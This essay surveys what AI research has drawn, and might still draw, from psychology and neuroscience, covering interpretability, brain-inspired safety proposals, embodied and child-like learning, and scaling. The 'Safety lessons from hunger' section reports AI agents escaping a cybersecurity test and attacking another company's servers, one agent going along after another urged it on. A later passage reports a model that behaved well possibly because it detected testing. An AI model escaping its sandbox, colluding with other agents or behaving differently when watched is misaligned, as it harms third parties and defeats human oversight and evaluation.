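AI researchers have big advantages over neuroscientists. They can record every neuron exactly, repeat an experiment with the same input, and undo any damage. But they lack a check that Olshausen and Field had in 1996, when they could compare the patterns in their program with real cells that physiologists had already recorded. The features in a sparse autoencoder belong to a second network that researchers have added, and there is no independent list of the model's true features to compare them with.

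Several results from 2025 suggest that this is a serious problem. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights and found features that seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large test only about 30% of the features matched. DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on the method after simpler classifiers did better at detecting harmful requests. A feature is more convincing if suppressing it changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way, as in the rhyming experiment. But Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

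### Safety lessons from hunger

Some neuroscientists think AI researchers could also learn from the brain how to make AI safer. Anthony Zador begins The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) with an incident from that July, in which about 700 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but carried on when another urged it to. In Zador's terms, the agents knew that their actions were harmful, meaning that they represented this fact internally, but did not care, meaning that the fact did not change what they did.

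Zador proposes learning from how a small set of wants keeps control over an animal's much larger cognitive system. There is good evidence that a few cells can have this kind of control. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to switch on certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and well-fed mice began eating within minutes. Switching on fewer than a thousand of these cells was enough to make the mice eat. But people can override hunger, as they do when they diet or go on hunger strike. The mouse experiment also doesn't show engineers how to give a language model a want that persuasion will not override.

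Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains a more detailed theory, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, of how wants might control a learning system. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem produces the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

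This does not explain how innate circuits can respond to ideas that evolution could not have anticipated. A scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of an admired colleague, but no innate circuit can recognise a "colleague". Byrnes suggests that some circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If certain patterns of thought have often come before an innate reaction, an assessor learns to connect them with it, and those thoughts can later trigger the reaction themselves. An engineer who understood this process might be able to connect an AI's learned concepts to motives that are good for people.

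The evidence supports parts of the theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which would make sense if evolution had stored many specific instructions there. Young songbirds' dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song they are trying to copy, so the brain can generate rewards from something it has learned. But Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details", and none of this evidence shows that applying it makes an AI system safer.

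The theory may not apply to current AI. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) writes that he is mainly worried about a future system with a learning algorithm like the cortex's. He thinks such a system would be different from a language model and more powerful. If language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, his account of the brain will be much less useful to safety researchers.

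*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI agents, with an "id" that maintains the system's drives and an "ego" that reasons and acts, but it does not test the system. The design sensibly keeps permissions outside the id, so an ordinary external security check, rather than the artificial drives, ultimately determines which actions the agent may carry out.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, covers a wider range of ideas, including training AI on brain data, copying the brain's architecture and using neuroscience methods to interpret models. The artificial visual cortex that made an image network harder to fool is some of the best evidence for this approach. But more reliable perception would not have helped with agents that understood the rules and broke them.

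### Does examining AI change how people build it?

These uses are evidence that AI research is still in contact with the study of minds and brains, but much weaker evidence that this study guides the design of AI. By the definitions used for the transformer's parts, Pfungst's horse and the bouncing puppet influenced the design of experiments on models, not the design of the models.

Using psychology to examine AI models can still affect what engineers build next. After finding that GPT-5 could not store new memories, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as the model gains experience. Psychology helped them choose the problem, but their example of such a module was an existing engineering technique rather than one based on the hippocampus.

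Companies also use these methods to check models before releasing them. During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that it was probably being tested, so it may have been behaving well only for that reason. Before the model's release in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers used a method with roots in neuroscience to suppress some of its internal representations of being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more, which gave the researchers a reason to trust their tests less.

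## Does AI need to return to the study of minds and brains?

Engineers can examine a finished model with methods from psychology and neuroscience without changing how they build the next one. Some researchers want them to go further, because they think AI will keep failing at certain things until engineers learn how people and animals do them. One group listed these things in 2016 and another did in 2022, so we can now check their predictions.

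### Learning like a child

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguished recognising patterns from building models. A system that recognises patterns looks for features that predict the right answer, while one that builds models tries to work out what caused the data, and can then explain what happened, imagine alternatives and plan. Lake and colleagues thought people mostly build models, while the deep learning of 2016 mostly recognised patterns.

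"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" named several ingredients that AI was missing. Two appear in infancy. Intuitive physics includes the expectation, present by about two months, that objects keep existing and do not pass through each other. Intuitive psychology includes the expectation that other people have goals. The other ingredients concern how people learn. They build causal models, combine familiar parts into new ideas (compositionality), and use what they learned from earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

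"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the Atari game Frostbite as a test case. The player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo, then has to get inside before time runs out. DeepMind's program practised for the equivalent of 924 hours and still scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96%, but they still needed far more practice than a person. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as dying as quickly as possible or only just beating a friend, while the program would have needed retraining.

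A reviewer objected that people bring years of experience to the game, while the program started from nothing. Lake and colleagues replied that this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines should not have to either. They accepted that a machine might learn the ingredients instead of having engineers build them in. That makes their claim more plausible but weakens it as an argument for returning to the study of minds and brains. If a network learns intuitive physics from videos, they were right that it matters, but the engineers did not need to consult a psychologist. They also called AI that ignores human thinking "perfectly reasonable", and recommended learning from people mainly for tasks that people do well.

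They had an example of what a return could achieve. Their handwriting program represented each character as a series of pen strokes, roughly the way people write it. After seeing a single example of an unfamiliar letter, the program could pick out other examples as accurately as people and more accurately than the convolutional networks of the time. By comparison, the standard training set for handwritten digits has 6,000 examples of each digit.

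### Moving like an animal

In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) based their argument on animals' abilities. AI could beat anyone at chess, but no machine could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set up the pieces and move them during a game. They believed that abstract thought depends on much older skills of perception and movement, and that if AI could match a mouse at these, the remaining step to human intelligence would be considerably smaller.

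Zador and his 26 co-authors, who included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, therefore proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Turing's original test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In the new one, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers could begin with simulated versions of simple animals such as worms and work up to primates. The group wanted a shared computing facility for this work, comparable to a particle accelerator or a large telescope.

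Zador and colleagues also pointed out how little energy brains use. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, and a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would take about 5,700 years to use that much. Brains also keep learning throughout life, and a child needs far less text than a language model does. These comparisons show that more efficient learning is possible and worth looking for, but they leave out evolution. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can acquire them quickly, so a fair account of an animal's training would include its ancestors' training too.

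### The case against a return

Richard Sutton, who had drawn on psychology to develop reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* in 2019. He argued that AI researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. In his account, this helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress later stalls, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that makes better use of growing computing power. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. He recommended two general methods, search and learning.

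This is a good argument against programming intuitive physics into a machine by hand, but a weaker one against borrowing a way of learning from animals, as Sutton himself had done. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were the wrong path because they learn from human text instead of from their own experience. Like Zador, he looked to animals, and thought anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

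Ankit Patel, the neuroscientist who asked why MICrONS had not done more for AI, applied the bitter lesson to research funding. He called it a "hard truth" that engineering intelligence "doesn't seem to require a really deep understanding of Intelligence". On grant panels, he had seen "jaw-dropping claims" that some expensive experiment would advance AI. He thought most neuroscientists should justify their work by what it might do for patients and "leave AI out of it". He made a few exceptions, including large AI models of whole brain areas and methods for auditing AI. He has an interest in auditing because he co-founded a company that does it.

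Gershman argues that researchers need a theory before they look at brain data, and that no "innocent eye" can simply see the computation in a recording. Software that searches recordings for patterns does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide what sort of pattern would be interesting and interpret the output.

This is more damaging to the hope that huge recordings will reveal new algorithms than to the programme based on child psychology. Gershman himself co-wrote *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. That paper starts with theories of what people compute and tests them against behaviour, so it does not depend on observation free of theory.

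Some AI researchers want only a little from neuroscience. In Zhao's *Inspired, but not mimicking* (2022), a panel discussion, the computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou says neuroscience can suggest what to try, but working out how to do it usually takes mathematics and engineering. His example is the attempt to copy the timing of neurons' spikes, which he thinks has had very limited algorithmic success in half a century.

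### What the aeroplane analogy leaves out

Zhou also uses the most popular argument against a return, that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same comparison in their AI textbook, where they write that people succeeded at artificial flight when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics.

The Wrights did study birds, though. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings. Orville later compared learning the secret of flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because you notice the important details only once you know the trick. On this view, which is close to Gershman's, birds have a modest role as a source of hints and a way to check ideas.

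The analogy also works only if AI has something like aerodynamics. The Wrights could measure lift and drag in a wind tunnel and use the results to design a wing. AI researchers have scaling laws that predict a model's average error, but no comparable theory that predicts which abilities a design will produce. And an aeroplane is better than a bird only for some purposes. It can carry 300 people across an ocean, but it cannot land on a branch or feed itself.

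### How the predictions have fared

The table scores the main things the two groups said AI lacked. Some of the evidence is from 2025, and newer models may do better.

| What AI was said to lack | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Passing Turing's original test | Achieved |
| Abstract reasoning | Achieved, at the level of research mathematics |
| Compositionality | Achieved in some tests |
| Intuitive psychology | Mostly achieved on standard tests |
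| Intuitive physics | Partly achieved |
| Causal models learned from observation | Doubtful |
| Learning from few examples | Achieved only after a great deal of earlier training |
| An animal's physical skill and flexibility | Not shown |
| Continual learning | Not shown |
| A brain's energy efficiency | Not for training, arguably for short answers |

In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI had passed the Turing test and that language models were still very poor at some kinds of reasoning. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The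 following month OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about shapes.

These results are some evidence against the idea that abstract thought has to rest on an animal's skills, because AI reached research mathematics without first being able to do what a mouse does.

Brenden Lake had said that compositionality needed attention, and he later helped to show that it required suitable training rather than a new architecture. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni taught people made-up words. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means three times, "dax fep" should mean three red circles. People gave the expected answer about 81% of the time. An ordinary transformer did about as well after training on many small invented languages, though it failed at kinds of combination that its training had not covered.

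In 2023 Tomer Ullman, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, tested intuitive psychology in GPT-3.5 by altering a standard puzzle in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". He made the bag transparent, but the model still answered that a person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. The next year James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on most of a set of intuitive psychology tests, including tests of false belief. Models have clearly improved, but Ullman's result is a reason to vary the puzzles before crediting a model with intuitive psychology.

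Intuitive physics has a similar history. In February 2025 researchers at Meta reported that a network with no built-in knowledge of objects, trained to predict missing parts of videos, could tell possible events from impossible ones 98% of the time on one test. In June another Meta group released a harder test with more complicated scenes. Most models did little better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

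Lake and colleagues had asked whether a network that predicts the motion of bouncing balls would learn anything like Newton's laws. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a version of this question in 2025 with simulated solar systems. Their transformer predicted the planets' paths very accurately. But when they adapted it to predict forces, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and different samples of the data implied different laws. A large language model can state Newton's law because people have written it down, but Vafa's result suggests that accurate prediction alone may not be enough to discover it.

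Computers have mastered the Atari game Frostbite, but mostly not in the way a person does. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, though the hardest took the equivalent of decades of play. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned 26 of the games from two hours of play each, by building a model of each game and planning with it. Its median score was above the human level, but on Frostbite it scored less than a tenth of what a person does. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, but only after training on trillions of words.

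Robots have improved without much help from neuroscience. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. The robot's software was built on a model trained on images and text. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a household robot and planned for human operators to guide it remotely through chores it had not learned. Both robots are still far from being able to pass for an animal.

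The case for learning from brains is stronger on memory and energy. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the 2025 test based on human intelligence research. The energy case depends on whether you count training or use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds, and many people would take longer than that to write the answer. Long reasoning tasks use much more, and training still takes an enormous amount of energy compared with what a brain uses.

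### Is scale the explanation?

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If so, making models bigger doesn't explain all of this progress, and there is reason to look for new ideas, in brains or elsewhere. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped to discover the scaling laws that changed Hassabis's mind, so he has no obvious reason to play down scale. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

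Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives figures for the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning after pretraining therefore seems to have mattered more than better prediction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning.

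"Algorithmic progress" can also include better data. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published methods for building models with each year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for newer architectures and training methods.

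Their largest experiments used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs, which may have made the new designs look worse than they are. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements bring worthwhile gains only in large models. In an invented example, a mixture of experts makes a small model 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. Dividing the gain from such improvements between algorithm and scale makes little sense.

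Finding better algorithms takes computing power too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If a company gives the same researchers four times the computing power, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9. Testing an idea from neuroscience uses computing power that researchers could use to test other ideas.

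So scale alone does not explain the progress, but Sutton never said it did. Reinforcement learning is one of the general methods he recommended, and a model that tries several lines of reasoning before it answers is doing something like search, which is another. Advocates of a return are right that reinforcement learning drew on psychology, but it did so decades ago, and none of these accounts attributes the recent gains to a new finding about minds or brains.

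### AI as a tool for theories of the mind

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that AI should go back to helping psychologists work out whether their theories make sense. They reject the assumption, shared by most people on both sides, that the purpose of AI is to build something with a mind. Suppose a theory says that people choose the best possible combination from 50 items. There are more than a thousand trillion combinations. If there is no shortcut to the best one, nobody could find it in a lifetime, so the theory cannot be right as it stands. A psychologist can learn this from the mathematics of computation without building a machine that chooses.

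They also tried to prove that engineers cannot build a human-like mind by training on human behaviour. They imagined an engineer with ideal tools who only has to find a program that matches people's responses to situations slightly better than chance. They showed that a practical method for always finding one would also solve a class of problems that most computer scientists believe no practical method can solve. They concluded that today's systems are at best "decoys", which imitate some human behaviour and can mislead psychologists who treat them as models of the mind.

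Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. It covers learning problems in general, including ones with no helpful structure, whereas human behaviour may have a lot of structure that a particular learning method can exploit. This seems right, because a method might be able to learn the patterns in human behaviour even if no method can learn every possible pattern.

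The proposal about what AI is for does not depend on the proof. A psychologist can want theories rather than products, however good the products become. But the proposal gives engineers no reason to change what they do, since a system does not have to think like a person to prove a theorem.

### What would change their minds?

A robot that passed the embodied Turing test without using anything from recent neuroscience would be strong evidence against Zador's programme. Lake's is harder to refute, because if a machine learned the missing ingredients from data, he could still say that they were necessary. A counterexample would be a system that handled new goals and altered games as easily as people do, but in which researchers looked for causal models and found none.

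Sutton and Ankit Patel should reconsider if a detail from a recent brain experiment improves a large model, an equally well-tuned alternative without the biology does not, and the advantage lasts as the model grows. The bitter lesson predicts that this advantage would shrink. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's brain-like hierarchy gave little or no advantage even in a small model. Gershman's argument would be much weaker if neuroscientists found a useful algorithm in their recordings that nobody in mathematics or engineering had already thought of.

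Van Rooij and colleagues would have to give up their impossibility claim if someone precisely described the structure of human behaviour and proved that a practical method can learn anything with that structure. Better AI would not persuade them, because they already expect engineers to produce convincing imitations.
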